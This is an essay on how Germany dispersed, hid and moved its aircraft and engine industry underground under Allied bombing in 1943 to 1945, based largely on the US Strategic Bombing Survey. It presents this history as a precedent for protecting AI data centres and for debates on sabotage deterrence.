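# Underground and dispersed war industry under bombing as a precedent for AI computing

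## How states protect industry from air attack, and why the question has returned

Strategic bombing is air attack on an enemy's industry, transport, energy and cities, rather than on its forces at the front. States that feared it have built fighters and anti-aircraft guns, but they have also tried to make their factories harder to find, reach or wreck. Germany did this hurriedly between 1943 and 1945, while it was being bombed, whereas Sweden and China did it in peacetime. The German case has an unusually detailed record because in 1944 the United States set up the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (the Survey) to examine the results on the ground.

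States have repeatedly used four methods to protect industry from air attack. Dispersal means splitting the work of one large plant among many smaller sites. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) says that Germany planned in 1944 to break up 27 main aircraft plants into 729 small ones, and had reached about 300 when the war ended. Concealment means keeping an attacker from learning where a plant is or what it does. The aircraft maker Messerschmitt put wooden assembly sheds under the trees near Augsburg and painted their roofs green, and the Allies never found the exact location of any of its forest factories. Hardening means protecting a site with rock, earth or concrete so that it can survive a hit. The Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) records that Allied bombs failed to get through the 12-foot concrete roofs of Germany's submarine pens.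 Relocation means moving industry to a region that is harder to reach. After British raids on Bremen in 1940 and 1941, the head of Focke-Wulf, another aircraft maker, decided to move production to four towns east and south-east of Berlin, out of range of bombers based in Britain.

In practice, these moves overlap. Focke-Wulf's move was also a dispersal, from one town to four, and a forest factory was small as well as hidden. Late in the war, when scattered production had become too hard to run, German planners turned to reconcentration, which means bringing dispersed work together again, usually underground or under concrete.

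The output lost by moving a factory should be assessed separately from the protection gained. A factory in a mine may survive the war almost undamaged and still produce too few engines to matter, because the lift is too small or the power keeps failing. A firm that disperses its work may lose weeks of production to the move, yet lose less than it would have by staying put. This last comparison is difficult because nobody can observe what the firm would have produced had it stayed.

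### The bombing of Germany

Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) tried daylight raids on German factories in 1940 but gave them up because of the losses. It then attacked oil, aluminium and aircraft plants at night, could not find them often enough, and turned to bombing whole cities. The US Army Air Forces, which began operations from Britain in August 1942, wanted to attack particular industries and therefore favoured daylight bombing. The US Department of Defense's *The U.S. Army Air Forces in World War II* recounts that Roosevelt, Churchill and their military chiefs kept both methods when they met at Casablanca in January 1943, with the Americans bombing by day and the British by night. Their stated aim was to dislocate Germany's military, industrial and economic system and to undermine the morale of its people. The combined offensive began on 10 June 1943, with the aircraft industry as first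 priority and ball bearings as a companion target. *Combined Bomber Offensive*, from the National Museum of the US Air Force, describes the two campaigns as loosely aligned.

Even in daylight, bombing was imprecise. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that, over the whole war, only about 20 per cent of the bombs American crews aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. A large raid was still likely to do heavy damage to a big factory complex, but a small, isolated building was a poor target, even if the Allies knew what it was used for.

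The larger problem in 1943 was that American fighters could not fly far enough to protect the bombers. On 14 October, 228 bombers attacked the ball-bearing works at Schweinfurt, which together with its neighbours made roughly half of Germany's bearings. The defenders shot down 62 of them, more than a quarter, and damaged another 138. The Americans suspended unescorted deep raids and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months. Managers at the main German bearing company used the time to move machines elsewhere, and had moved 549 by February 1944, according to *Big Week*, a chapter of the official history The Army Air Forces in World War II.

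Long-range escort changed the campaign. The P-51 Mustang arrived in December 1943, and by late January, according to Wueschner's *Operation Argument ('Big Week')*, the Eighth Air Force in England had enough P-51s and P-47s with extra fuel tanks to go back into Germany. During Big Week, from 20 to 25 February 1944, the Eighth and the smaller Fifteenth Air Force, based in Italy, attacked the aircraft industry. Losses on the last day suggest how much escort helped. The Eighth, which had escort, lost 31 of 738 bombers, while the Fifteenth, which had none for the deepest part of its flight, lost 33 of 176.

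Some 3,800 American bombers attacked during the week and dropped almost 10,000 tons of bombs, while the RAF made five heavy night raids on cities with the same industries. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* gives the Survey's estimate that the attacks damaged or destroyed 75 per cent of the buildings in plants that accounted for 90 per cent of German aircraft production. The German government ordered the whole industry to disperse and handed it to a new emergency body, the Fighter Staff (*Jägerstab*), under the armaments ministry. Production then rose, and the German air force accepted more aircraft in March than in January. The factories had far more plant than they used, and most of the machine tools survived when the roofs above them collapsed.

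Germany still lost the air battle because it could not replace its experienced pilots as it did its aircraft. Once the German fighters were weakened, the Allies turned to synthetic oil plants in May 1944 and, from September, to railways and canals inside Germany. Weekly freight loadings fell from about 900,000 cars in mid-August to 214,000 in early March 1945. This was a serious problem for any industry that now had to move parts between dozens of sites. Most of the bombing came late in the war. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The USSBS' Eye on Europe* (2011), 85.9 per cent of the American tonnage dropped on Germany fell after the Normandy landings of 6 June 1944. The order to disperse therefore came before the heaviest attacks, which were no longer aimed mainly at aircraft factories.

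### The Strategic Bombing Survey

During the war, the Allies could not tell how well the German moves were working. Analysts saw wrecked buildings in aerial photographs and inferred that production had been lost too. Allied intelligence estimated that Germany built 655 single-engine fighters a month in the first half of 1944. The Army Air Forces in World War II gives the true average as 1,581.

The idea of checking on the spot came from inside the Army Air Forces. McMullen (2001), in *The United States Strategic Bombing Survey and Air Force Doctrine*, traces it to the intelligence and planning staffs, which both had the idea at about the same time in March 1944. Roosevelt approved it in September, and the secretary of war formally established the Survey on 3 November. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, chose Franklin D'Olier, the president of the Prudential insurance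 company, to lead it. When D'Olier protested that he was no airman, Arnold replied that this was why he wanted him. The directors under D'Olier included the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and the Wall Street financier Paul Nitze. *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008) reports that a recruiter told Nitze he was looking for people who knew nothing about air power. *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (Air University Press, 1987), a reprint of the summary reports, gives the planned staff as 300 civilians, 350 officers and 500 enlisted men. The staff eventually numbered close to 1,600.

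The Survey's field teams followed close behind the advancing armies because records could vanish within days of a town's capture. Four Survey members died doing this work. At factories, the teams rounded up the production managers, took photographs and went through the accounts. They found government papers in safe-deposit vaults, barns, caves, a hen house and, twice, in coffins. Nitze, Galbraith and others spent ten days questioning their most valuable witness, Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Speer told them where to find his reports to Hitler and gave them the keys and combination to the Munich safe that held many of them.

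The Survey produced 212 volumes on the European war. The most useful one on protective moves is the report of its aircraft division, whose team included a professor of aeronautical engineering, the chief engineer of an aviation insurer and a former planner of aircraft supply for the British government. Their knowledge of factories shows in the attention they gave to jigs, lifts and ventilation. But the report has a lower standing than the Survey's summaries, because a division's conclusions represent only that division. McMullen points out that only six of the Survey's hundreds of reports carry the chairman's official seal.

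The Survey has weaknesses as evidence, starting with its sponsor, the Army Air Forces, which wanted to become an independent service. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told D'Olier that the findings would serve as a basis for planning the future of American air forces. The historian Gian Gentile has accused the Survey of favouring air power, citing a 1947 volume on the Pacific war in which General Orvil Anderson's division declared that air power had dominated warfare on land and at sea. McMullen, himself an air force officer, answers that the volume gave one division's view and came out after the chairman's office had finished its final reports. This is a reasonable defence of the summary reports but a weaker one of the division reports, which contain most of the detail on dispersal and underground plants.

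The US Strategic Bombing Survey's bias would likely lead it to attribute a great deal of lost production to bombing, including whatever Germany lost by dispersing its own factories. Its aircraft division's claim that bombing would have been worthwhile even if it had only forced the industry to disperse therefore calls for caution, given who commissioned the work. The survey's many findings that embarrassed its sponsor deserve more trust. It found no evidence that the bloody raids on the ball-bearing industry had any measurable effect on essential war production, and it openly reported that aircraft output rose after Big Week.

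Every senior German whom the aircraft division questioned engaged in what it called "buck passing", trying to prove that someone else was to blame for the fate of the German air force. An industrialist who had opposed dispersal had a motive to exaggerate its drawbacks, and an official who had ordered it had a motive to play them down. The investigators did reject one favourite excuse, that too many aircraft models and design changes had held up production, because American manufacturers had faced the same difficulty.

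Even the production figures are open to some doubt. German fighter acceptances peaked at 3,375 in September 1944, yet only a minority of these aircraft appeared in combat. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found no clear explanation for what happened to the rest. It said that some may have been lost on the way to their bases or grounded for lack of fuel and pilots, and that some may have existed only in inflated statistics. Estimates of how many aircraft went unbuilt because factories were moved for protection are therefore uncertain too.

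The investigators could not visit targets in Soviet-held territory, including Focke-Wulf's four eastern towns, so relocation has the thinnest evidence of the four moves. The aircraft division also found it very difficult to establish even how much floor space a company occupied once it had spread into textile mills and car barns. In the last months of the war the railways, the power supply and the fuel supply all failed more or less together, and the division judged it impossible to determine how much each form of attack had contributed to the collapse. The Survey warned in its 1945 summary that what had worked or failed over Europe might turn out differently under other conditions.

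### Why the question has returned

The question has returned because of artificial intelligence (AI). Developers train and run AI models on compute, meaning chips and the power, cooling and networks that the chips need. Producing a model takes weeks or months of continuous computation, called a training run, and the most advanced models are trained in very large data centres. Data centres came under attack in 2026, which made protecting them a practical concern. Their protection also matters to a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The threat can deter a rival only while its project remains within reach. Writers on deterrence disagree about whether it would remain so. Some expect a determined state to scatter, hide or harden its computing, while others maintain that data centres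 on this scale cannot go underground at all. Germany tried these same measures with its aircraft factories.

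## How Germany split its aircraft industry into hundreds of small plants

### Factories designed with bombing in mind

German planners considered the threat of air attack well before the war. The Air Ministry, which financed most of the aircraft industry's growth after 1933, had firms build their new plants in open country outside the towns. It also limited nearly every building to a ground area of about 75,000 square feet, or less than two acres. A typical plant therefore had several medium-sized buildings spread over 30 or 40 acres, far enough apart that a hit on one would not wreck its neighbours. This layout made production less efficient even in peacetime. Frydag, the industrialist who later chaired the aircraft makers' main committee, told the US Strategic Bombing Survey that such plants were 20 to 25 per cent less efficient than one large building would have been.

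Gilbert, a member of the Survey's aircraft team, explained in *The Air Offensive Against Germany* (1946) that managers normally gave each part or subassembly two production centres. Parts made in different places had to fit together. Workers built wings and fuselages in jigs, heavy steel frames that hold the pieces in exact position for joining. Every plant that built a given aircraft had a set of production jigs and a master jig for checking them. The master jigs went regularly to a central point, where inspectors compared them with a single control jig. German jigs were also easy to move, because toolmakers bolted them together from standard components and did not fix them permanently to the floor.

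This system proved useful in May 1944, when bombs destroyed Focke-Wulf's only source of tail assemblies, at Posen. The committee coordinating production of the company's FW 190 fighter took identical assemblies from Arado and Fieseler, which built the same aircraft under licence. Focke-Wulf's assembly lines could use them while the Posen work resumed at scattered sites.

The industry also had spare capacity. Most factories ran a single shift until 1944, so a firm that lost half its floor space could in theory make up the loss by running a second shift in the remaining half.

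### Focke-Wulf's move and the unused plan

After the raids on Bremen, Focke-Wulf chose four eastern towns, Marienburg, Posen, Sorau and Cottbus, to assemble and test its fighters. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's plant report on Focke-Wulf (1945) dates the start of the move to 1940, whereas Gilbert puts the decision in late 1941. The company had an order for 300 fighters a month and assigned 125 to each town, so it could in theory lose one site and still fill the order.

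In practice the four sites depended on one another. Cottbus had the main fuselage shops, Sorau did most of the machining, and Posen supplied large components to the rest. All of them got their jigs from one plant at Gassen, which made it a single source, a site whose loss stops all work that needs its product. The Allies bombed Gassen only once, and the Survey's investigators thought a determined second attack might have crippled production.

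Distance protected the eastern plants until October 1943, when American bombers wrecked the one at Marienburg on the longest raid they had yet flown. As the daylight attacks grew heavier, Focke-Wulf and the other FW 190 builders prepared standby workshops with reserve tools near their main plants, so that staff could move surviving machines and parts there after a raid and resume work. Focke-Wulf, which had first moved out of range, was now also dispersing around each of its new locations.

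Few other firms had done as much. In 1942 the Air Ministry completed a study of how to disperse the whole aircraft industry, but the US Strategic Bombing Survey found that nobody put the plan into effect. The high command disliked it because it was so plainly defensive, and industrialists objected that dispersal would be inefficient and costly. In April 1942 the ministry did order firms to spread their stores of materials among neighbouring towns. Messerschmitt believed until 1943 that its main plants, at Augsburg and Regensburg, were beyond the reach of bombers from Britain.

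### Ball bearings after Schweinfurt

On the morning after the American raid on Schweinfurt in October 1943, Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, called an emergency meeting in Berlin and demanded to know why the ball-bearing industry had not dispersed. A plan to disperse it had existed for a year. According to Gilbert, Göring calmed down when someone reminded him of his promise that the air force would protect Germany from such attacks.

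The meeting ordered the bearing makers to carry out that plan, but it also took steps that worked faster. Officials confiscated the bearings held by manufacturers, distributors and large users, which turned out to be a surprisingly large stock, and reissued them only as needed. Hitler gave a special commissioner, Kessler, full power to deal with the emergency. Aircraft firms also had to redesign their products to use fewer bearings. This was easier because bearing salesmen had persuaded designers to fit many that served no real purpose. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that designers removed up to 80 per cent of the bearings from airframes, but practically none from engines. Focke-Wulf changed to plain bearings in its control systems, though its production manager said the redesign took considerable time.

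Accounts of the recovery in bearing production differ. Schweinfurt's output in September 1943, after the first raid, was 35 per cent of its earlier level. The aircraft division of the US Strategic Bombing Survey wrote that bearing production was almost normal again three months after the raids. The Survey's *Summary Report* (1945) places the return to pre-raid levels in the autumn of 1944, after further attacks. Those attacks may have undone an early recovery, which would explain part of the gap. The *Summary Report* is probably more reliable, since the aircraft division described its own treatment of components as relatively superficial.

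The aircraft factories did not run out of bearings in either version. Stocks and redesign were probably the main reasons in the first months, because a machine that has been moved adds nothing to output until it is running again. Dispersal did more to protect production from later raids than to help it recover from earlier ones.

Other components were just as exposed. Bosch, in Stuttgart, was practically the only maker of magnetos, which supply the spark in an aircraft engine. The aircraft division thought an attack on Bosch before September 1943 might have delayed the aircraft programme by several months. That autumn the Air Ministry required at least two sources for every component unless the plant was underground. Bosch moved some of its work to Silesia and later to Moravia, and split the rest among 70 shops around Stuttgart. Despite this requirement, one firm in Karlsruhe remained the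 only final producer of armoured hose, which every type of aircraft used, until the end of the war.

### The general order and the Fighter Staff

The general order to disperse came only in late February 1944, after Big Week. The Fighter Staff, which had to carry it out, grew out of a quarrel over raw materials. Field Marshal Erhard Milch ran aircraft procurement at the Air Ministry, and his allocations had shrunk all winter while Speer's ministry favored the army. Milch proposed the staff to Speer as a joint emergency body and became its first chief. Within days he lost the post to Otto Saur, one of Speer's officials, who was in daily contact with Hitler.

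The Fighter Staff had to raise fighter production immediately while breaking up the fighter factories. Saur lengthened the working week to 72 hours, and from March to September plants ran seven days a week. Workers on these hours received more meat, along with cigarettes, chocolate and cognac. Couriers rushed scarce parts between factories. Managers who fell behind schedule faced arrest, and the Fighter Staff threatened to send some to the concentration camp at Dachau.

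It also kept repair squads ready in Berlin. According to the plant report, one squad reached Focke-Wulf's plant at Sorau at seven in the evening after an afternoon raid and worked through the night. By eight the next morning, trucks were leaving to collect replacement machine tools from other firms in the area, using an inventory that the local armaments office kept for this purpose. The machine-tool plant was running again 48 hours after the raid.

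Production rose so fast under Saur that some credited him with a miracle. The US Strategic Bombing Survey rejected this because the ministry had already approved large increases in August and October 1943, and firms had ordered the materials and begun making the parts. The raids of late 1943 then hit mainly final assembly, so unfinished work piled up. Saur turned this backlog into aircraft, partly by shifting effort from the early stages of production to the late ones and by holding back spare parts. The dispersal programme therefore looks more successful than it was, because the industry broke up its factories when it had an unusually large stock of half-finished work to complete.

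Saur gave the target of 729 small sites under interrogation. That is exactly 27 sites for each of the 27 main plants, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a count of available buildings. His numbers were not always reliable, since German records did not support his claims about how many aircraft models he had cancelled. The aircraft division counted about 300 sites at the end of the war, while Gilbert gives 329 for March and April 1944 alone, at distances from a few miles to several hundred. Investigators may have counted sites differently, but on either figure the programme reached less than half its target.

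The engine makers dispersed about 51 plants to 249 locations between April and August 1944. Some of those 51 had already come from an earlier dispersal.

### Moving a plant without stopping it

Each manufacturer had to find its own buildings, using the 1942 study as a guide. Many took over textile mills or car barns, and space was fairly easy to get because fighters had priority after February. The new sites normally operated as branches rather than subcontractors, so the parent company kept control of the work.

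Next, before moving, the old plant ran extra shifts to stockpile parts or subassemblies, which final assembly could use while the machines were in transit. A few firms had surplus machines or jigs and could set up the new site before dismantling the old one. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that dispersal still normally caused a temporary drop in output. Sometimes the stockpile was far too small. The mechanisms that turn the blades of a stopped propeller edge-on to the wind were in critically short supply for several months after their maker moved from Hamburg to Marburg.

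Finally, the authorities ordered the workers to follow their machines. This limited the loss of production, because the people at the new site already knew the job, but it was possible only because the state could compel them to go. In October 1944 Germans made up 52 per cent of the airframe workforce. Another 36 per cent were foreigners, some of them volunteers and many coerced, and the remaining 12 per cent were prisoners of war and Jews. At Focke-Wulf more than half of the employees were slave labourers by the later part of the war. Many of its western European workers had arrived on one- or two-year contracts, which the authorities in Berlin later told the company to stop honouring.

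Junkers, the largest airframe company, told investigators that it had spent about 50 million Reichsmarks on dispersal. It employed about 49,000 people in its own airframe plants in October 1944, and the ordinary wage was about one mark an hour. Dispersal therefore cost about 1,000 hours' basic pay for each of these workers, or about 14 weeks' pay at Saur's 72-hour week.

### The trouble with running scattered plants

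After dispersal, parts that had once been carried across a yard had to go by rail. Subassemblies sometimes came from places several hundred miles apart, and some of the new sites had poor connections. Moving the plants also put a heavy load on the railways. The system of matching jigs depended on transport too, because master jigs had to travel between plants for checking. If a master jig could not be moved, a plant that had lost its tools in a raid had no way to prove that the replacements were accurate. The railways' later collapse made these problems far worse.

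Experienced managers were harder to disperse than machines. Gilbert thought the shortage of supervisors created an impossible situation, and the shortage of inspectors was almost as bad. The Air Ministry had to inspect several times as many plants while losing staff to the army draft, so it deputised the companies' own inspectors to approve their work. Saur told it to stop in March 1944. The ministry officially complied but kept using company inspectors because it had nobody else to send.

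Göring complained that parts from different sources no longer fitted properly and that even landing-gear wheels did not always match. Accounts differ on how much this harmed the finished aircraft. *The Effects of Poor Quality Assurance during German Aviation Manufacturing* (Gallant 2018) counts scattered production among the causes of poor quality that contributed to the air force's failure. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found no conclusive evidence that production faults reduced performance by more than 5 to 10 per cent, and tests of German aircraft in England in 1945 suggested that quality had held up until the end of the war. Those tests are good evidence about aircraft that could fly, but less useful for judging how many parts inspectors rejected or how often aircraft broke down in service.

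Frydag, a director of two aircraft firms, estimated that dispersal also required about 20 per cent more workers, most of them indirect workers, who move, inspect, plan or repair things rather than make the product. He put their share of the workforce at a little over 40 per cent before the emergency dispersal and something over 50 per cent after it. These estimates are at least consistent with each other. If a plant with 100 workers, 42 of them indirect, takes on 20 more indirect workers, it has 62 out of 120, or 52 per cent. The estimates are one man's, but German records also show a high share of indirect workers. In October 1944 they made up 57 per cent of the staff in the airframe companies' own plants, though dispersal was not the only reason.

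Focke-Wulf's production manager estimated that dispersal had raised production costs by 20 to 30 per cent. The plant report lists his reasons. Each site needed its own fire precautions and first-aid post, and the company had to provide narrow-gauge railways to bring workers from the towns. It could not afford to duplicate highly specialised machines at every location, so some work went back to slower methods. Milch likewise blamed much of the whole industry's low efficiency on small plants and short production runs.

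Tooling became a bottleneck because every new branch needed jigs while bombed plants needed replacements. Kurt Tank, the head of Focke-Wulf, said in February 1944 that his company had already lost about three million man-hours of work on jigs and other tools to Allied attacks. Officials tried and failed to get toolmakers back from the armed forces. The aircraft division thought this shortage partly explained why production fell behind schedule in the second half of 1944.

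Dispersal also made design changes harder. A change to a wing now meant new instructions, and perhaps altered jigs, at every site that made the part. Firms usually limited the problem by having each plant build only one version of an aircraft, but the division still judged it practically impossible to introduce changes efficiently. The scattered sites also tied up more material, because each had to hold its own stock. The aircraft builder Ernst Heinkel was convinced that Saur had carried dispersal much too far, and a Junkers official, Cambeis, said the same about aircraft engines. Both men spoke for companies that dispersal had disrupted, but they objected to how far Saur had gone, which was a narrower complaint than the one industrialists had made in 1942.

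### Factories in the forest

Messerschmitt tried ordinary dispersal and underground plants before concluding that the woods near Augsburg offered the best quick solution. It built more than a dozen forest factories, many of them to make the Me 262 jet fighter. The US Strategic Bombing Survey considered them in many ways Germany's most successful form of dispersal.

The plant at Horgau, about seven miles west of Augsburg, was typical. It had 21 wooden buildings, seven of them workers' barracks, and employed 845 people on two shifts. Its total floor space was about 25,000 square feet, a third of what the Air Ministry had once allowed for a single building. The wing shop was a shed 300 feet long and 50 feet wide. Treetops met over the roofs, and short, easily hidden access roads led to the Autobahn. Workers at Horgau assembled wing panels, nose sections and tail sections, and those at a second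 forest plant nearby put the aircraft together. Test pilots used the Autobahn as their runway.

This arrangement avoided some of the usual difficulties. Wooden sheds were cheap and quick to build, and Gilbert reported good working conditions in them. The plants were clustered within one district, so finished wings did not have to be moved far. The work also suited the sheds, because a fighter is small and assembling its frame takes jigs and hand labour more than heavy machinery.

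Engine production differed because it needed many precision machine tools and elaborate test stands. The Me 262's engines came from a Junkers plant in tunnels at Nordhausen, so even a well-hidden forest factory relied on deliveries from far away. Messerschmitt also had few forest plants, and they became available only in the last months of the war. Most of the industry dispersed to the mills and car barns. Gilbert found that within a few months of the general order there was an insistent demand to reconcentrate underground.

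## Moving factories into mines, tunnels and concrete bunkers

Managers wanted to go underground because they lacked the supervisors, inspectors and transport to run dozens of branches, and because they were losing working hours to air-raid alarms. German industrialists had considered mines and tunnels poor places to make anything, but the US Strategic Bombing Survey found that alarms and raids eventually took up so much time that underground space became welcome by comparison. The government also paid for the conversions.

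The Survey treated reconcentration as the stage after dispersal, but Gilbert could not tell whether German planners had ever meant the scattered plants to be permanent. Perz (2023), in *KZ-Zwangsarbeit für eine rationelle Rüstungsproduktion im Luftkrieg*, draws on Messerschmitt's papers and ministry minutes that largely settle this question. The Air Ministry began searching intensively for underground space in September 1943, five months before the general order to disperse, and by November Milch regarded dispersal above ground as an interim solution. The two programmes therefore overlapped from the start. Dispersal probably went faster because converting a textile mill took far less work than converting a mine.

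Germany moved production of its secret weapons underground first. After the RAF bombed the research station at Peenemünde in August 1943, V-2 rocket production moved into tunnels near Nordhausen. Jet engines followed, then piston engines for fighters, and finally the fighters themselves. Gilbert dates the all-out effort to the summer of 1944. German plans from that summer called for nearly three million square metres (about 32 million square feet) of underground or partly underground space. For comparison, the airframe companies had about 42 million square feet in October 1944, by the Survey's rough count.

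Perz reports that most existing caves, mines and tunnels were too damp, too hard to reach or the wrong size and shape for efficient production. Road tunnels looked promising because traffic could easily take another route. Messerschmitt considered two at Eschenlohe in Bavaria, 60 and 230 metres long, and the firm that had built them promised to have them ready in six weeks. But the concrete extensions to protect the entrances took many months, and the planned space totalled only 6,000 square metres (about 65,000 square feet). A company that spread its work over several tunnels of this size would still have had the transport and staffing problems of dispersal.

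In the autumn of 1943 planners therefore discussed building new factory space, either in grids of tunnels or in domed concrete bunkers of up to ten storeys. Göring preferred bunkers because a large one could hold a whole production line. Speer opposed them, mainly because they would overload the construction industry. The tunnels went ahead first because they needed much less material.

### Turning a quarry into a factory

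The work on two hills at Porta Westfalica, on the river Weser, shows what a conversion involved. *Chapter Two Porta Westfalica* reconstructs it from German project files and Allied investigators' reports. Hans Kammler, a construction chief in the SS, managed at least 25 such projects at once. For each one his office prepared a file with a map, the name of the company that would move in, and the floor space, electricity and water it would need.

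The western hill contained an old sandstone quarry almost 100 yards long, about 40 feet wide and more than 55 feet high. The quarry was so high that builders could make four levels by adding reinforced-concrete floors and stairs, and they had to remove little rock. They closed the mouth with a concrete blast wall four feet thick, leaving an opening on each level for materials. An electric lift at the back carried two tons, and a hand-operated hoist raised heavy machines up the outside of the wall. Goods travelled by truck because the road to the entrance was steep.

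Ventilation required the most elaborate equipment. A fan drew in outside air and pushed it through a water spray, which removed dust and, in hot weather, cooled the air. Steam heaters then warmed it as needed, and metal ducts carried it to each floor. The system was meant to change the air eight times an hour and hold it at 65 to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, with relative humidity of 58 to 65 per cent. A gutter along the ground-floor walls caught the water that seeped from the rock.

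The other services depended on equipment outside the hill. Electricity arrived at 6,000 volts, and the switchgear room stood outside next to the boilers. Pumps filled storage tanks from the town's water supply, and sewage ran untreated into the Weser. The rock and the blast wall protected the machine tools, but a bomb on the hillside could have cut off their power and heat.

Builders started this conversion in the autumn of 1943 and finished it by the middle of 1944. The company Böhme made ball bearings on the lower two floors from about September. The balls came from Schweinfurt and elsewhere and the casings from Böhme's parent plant in Minden, so the underground shop mainly did final assembly.

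Digging was not always the main cause of delay. Work on the eastern hill's lower tunnels began on 13 March 1944, and the first 54,000 square feet were ready eleven weeks later. The airframe maker Ambi-Budd spent June and July moving in, but after August the authorities gave the space to a company that made lubricating oil.

In the upper tunnels, the Germans rebuilt a Philips radio-valve factory from Eindhoven in the Netherlands, down to the same inspection benches. Construction took from March to September, but production began only in February 1945. The factory was supposed to make 12,000 valves a day but produced only 7,000 working valves in all. Dust got into many of the others, and some of the workers, most of them young Jewish women and girls from concentration camps, sabotaged what they made.

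### The Goldfisch plant

The Survey's fullest account of an underground factory concerns Daimler-Benz, which made engines for German fighters. After a March 1944 air raid on its main plant at Genshagen, south of Berlin, the company moved part of the work to a gypsum mine above the river Neckar, near Neckarelz. The code name was *Goldfisch*.

Daimler-Benz planned to put 7,000 workers and 2,500 machine tools in about 500,000 square feet of the mine, or about 71 square feet per worker, against 117 in the airframe companies' own plants. Engine parts take up less room than wings, but Perz notes that every firm planned to pack its machines more tightly underground. Goldfisch would make crankshafts, cylinder heads and connecting rods, and Genshagen would still assemble the engines, so the plan relied from the start on a rail link more than 250 miles long.

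An SS organisation was responsible for preparing the mine. Its entrance was about 100 feet up a hillside, at the end of a primitive road. Workers had to level the floors, install ventilation, electricity and sanitation, and open a second entrance when the first proved too small for the flow of people and materials. According to Battlefields WW2's *Flugmotorenwerk Goldfisch*, an enthusiasts' history, the machines and about 5,000 workers and technicians moved to the mine in early May 1944, less than two months after the first prisoners arrived to enlarge it.

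If that date is right, the factory moved in long before its services were ready. Builders laid a railway spur to a point halfway up the slope, but they did not finish the lift from there to the plant until the beginning of 1945. The underground kitchen opened that January. The builders never finished the pumping station on the Neckar or the storage sheds. They did not finish the barracks either, so workers lodged in nearby towns. They never built the planned underground power station. Goldfisch took its electricity from the local community's supply, and production stopped whenever bombs damaged the local generating plants.

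Long periods of high humidity underground harmed the machine tools. To get enough air, managers often left the tunnel entrances open and ventilated the mine with unheated air, and the draughts made many workers ill. In one tunnel, loose rock fell from the roof, killing people and damaging machines. The Survey judged precision work on engine parts almost impossible in these conditions.

During the winter, air attacks on the railways interrupted deliveries of materials and made it hard to work with Genshagen. In the spring of 1945, low-flying aircraft attacked local roads and railways until work stopped entirely. On 23 March heavy bombers attacked the railway bridge near the plant, damaging the power cables, the main waterworks, the access road and the railway. Some bombs hit the hill directly above the mine, shaking loose a few rocks but doing no serious damage.

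The Daimler-Benz managers concluded that an underground plant needed at least its own power, water, forge and foundry. They said it should also assemble its own product and have underground transport for workers and materials. Without all this, they told the Survey, working underground was "a hopeless undertaking". The managers were explaining a failure and had a motive to blame the site, but the March raid supports what they said about power, water and transport. Their list describes a complete engine works underground, and Gilbert found no underground plant in Germany that had brought all its operations together.

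### Salt mines, lifts and the approaching front

Most existing sites were entered through either a vertical shaft or a hillside tunnel. Deep mines had plenty of overburden (the rock or earth above the working space), but everyone and everything had to go through the shaft. People could walk and trucks could drive into a tunnel, but the danger of a cave-in usually kept the working spaces narrow.

Junkers had one of the better deep sites, a salt mine at Tarthun, near Magdeburg. About 2,400 people worked there in 200,000 square feet, assembling parts for three types of aircraft and completing some of the aircraft. The pure salt walls absorbed moisture, the ventilation was adequate, and the managers had no complaint about the space. They did have difficulty with the lift to the factory, 1,600 feet down, which was so small that workers had to travel up and down continually for the shifts to change.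 The Survey thought this undoubtedly made production less efficient, but did not estimate by how much.

Büssing, which built Daimler-Benz engines under licence, also chose a salt mine, with much worse results. Ventilation was poor, the air became very humid, and the precision machine tools corroded badly. Some machines were damaged on the way in, and the larger ones had to be dismantled to fit in the shaft. Gilbert reported serious corrosion and inadequate shafts at several salt mines, so Tarthun was probably the exception. The contrast suggests salt mines were usable where a company could keep the air dry.

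In June 1944 the engine maker BMW began moving into a railway tunnel at Markirch, near Strasbourg. It finished the move by September, but the Allied armies arrived before the plant had produced anything significant. BMW abandoned the tunnel and sent the machines back to dispersed sites around Munich, their second move in the months when Germany most needed engines.

Other firms used whatever sites they could find. Škoda moved some of its engine work into a granite quarry near Budapest, and Henschel built parts of bombers in an unfinished subway tunnel on the edge of Berlin. Such sites could protect a few operations but could not hold a large aircraft factory.

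### New tunnels at Gusen and Kahla

Messerschmitt gave up the Eschenlohe tunnels for a much larger project at St. Georgen an der Gusen in Austria, code-named *Bergkristall* (rock crystal). Company and ministry officials settled on the site in January 1944. Roluf Lucht, a Messerschmitt director, told Milch that geologists knew of nothing better in all Germany. The rock was easy to dig and needed little lining. The site was also close to the Danube and had a direct rail connection.

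Messerschmitt's Regensburg company already had workshops beside the concentration camp at Gusen. In May 1944 these and similar workshops at the Flossenbürg camp accounted for about 35 per cent of the company's output. That figure does not measure what the tunnels produced, since the workshops began separately from the underground project. Perz establishes that by the spring of 1945 Bergkristall was the largest underground site Messerschmitt had brought into operation.

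The plan for Kahla, near Weimar, was even larger. Messerschmitt intended to build the Me 262 entirely underground, in converted mines there and at nearby Kamsdorf. The Survey called it the largest underground production complex in Germany. Production was to begin in March 1945 and reach 1,000 aircraft a month by the end of the year. According to Weapons and Warfare, a website that republishes military history, Kahla had around 15,000 workers and cost about 30 million Reichsmarks, but completed only 15 to 26 aircraft before American troops arrived on 12 April.

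On these figures, Kahla built fewer aircraft in total than it was supposed to build in a single day, and construction alone cost more than a million marks per aircraft. The figures are second-hand estimates, but they fit the Survey's statement that production had scarcely started. The works were conspicuous from the air, and Allied intelligence found them easily. Kahla failed mainly because it started too late, so its output is weak evidence of what a finished plant could have done.

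### The prisoners who built the plants

Labour was one of the biggest obstacles to the digging. Perz describes how Speer and Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, agreed that the SS would supply thousands of concentration camp prisoners. The Nazi leadership also thought that using prisoners would keep the work secret. Bartuschka's *Das NS-Rüstungswerk REIMAHG im Walpersberg bei Kahla* treats Kahla as part of a wider attempt to build bombproof factories quickly, with no regard for human life.

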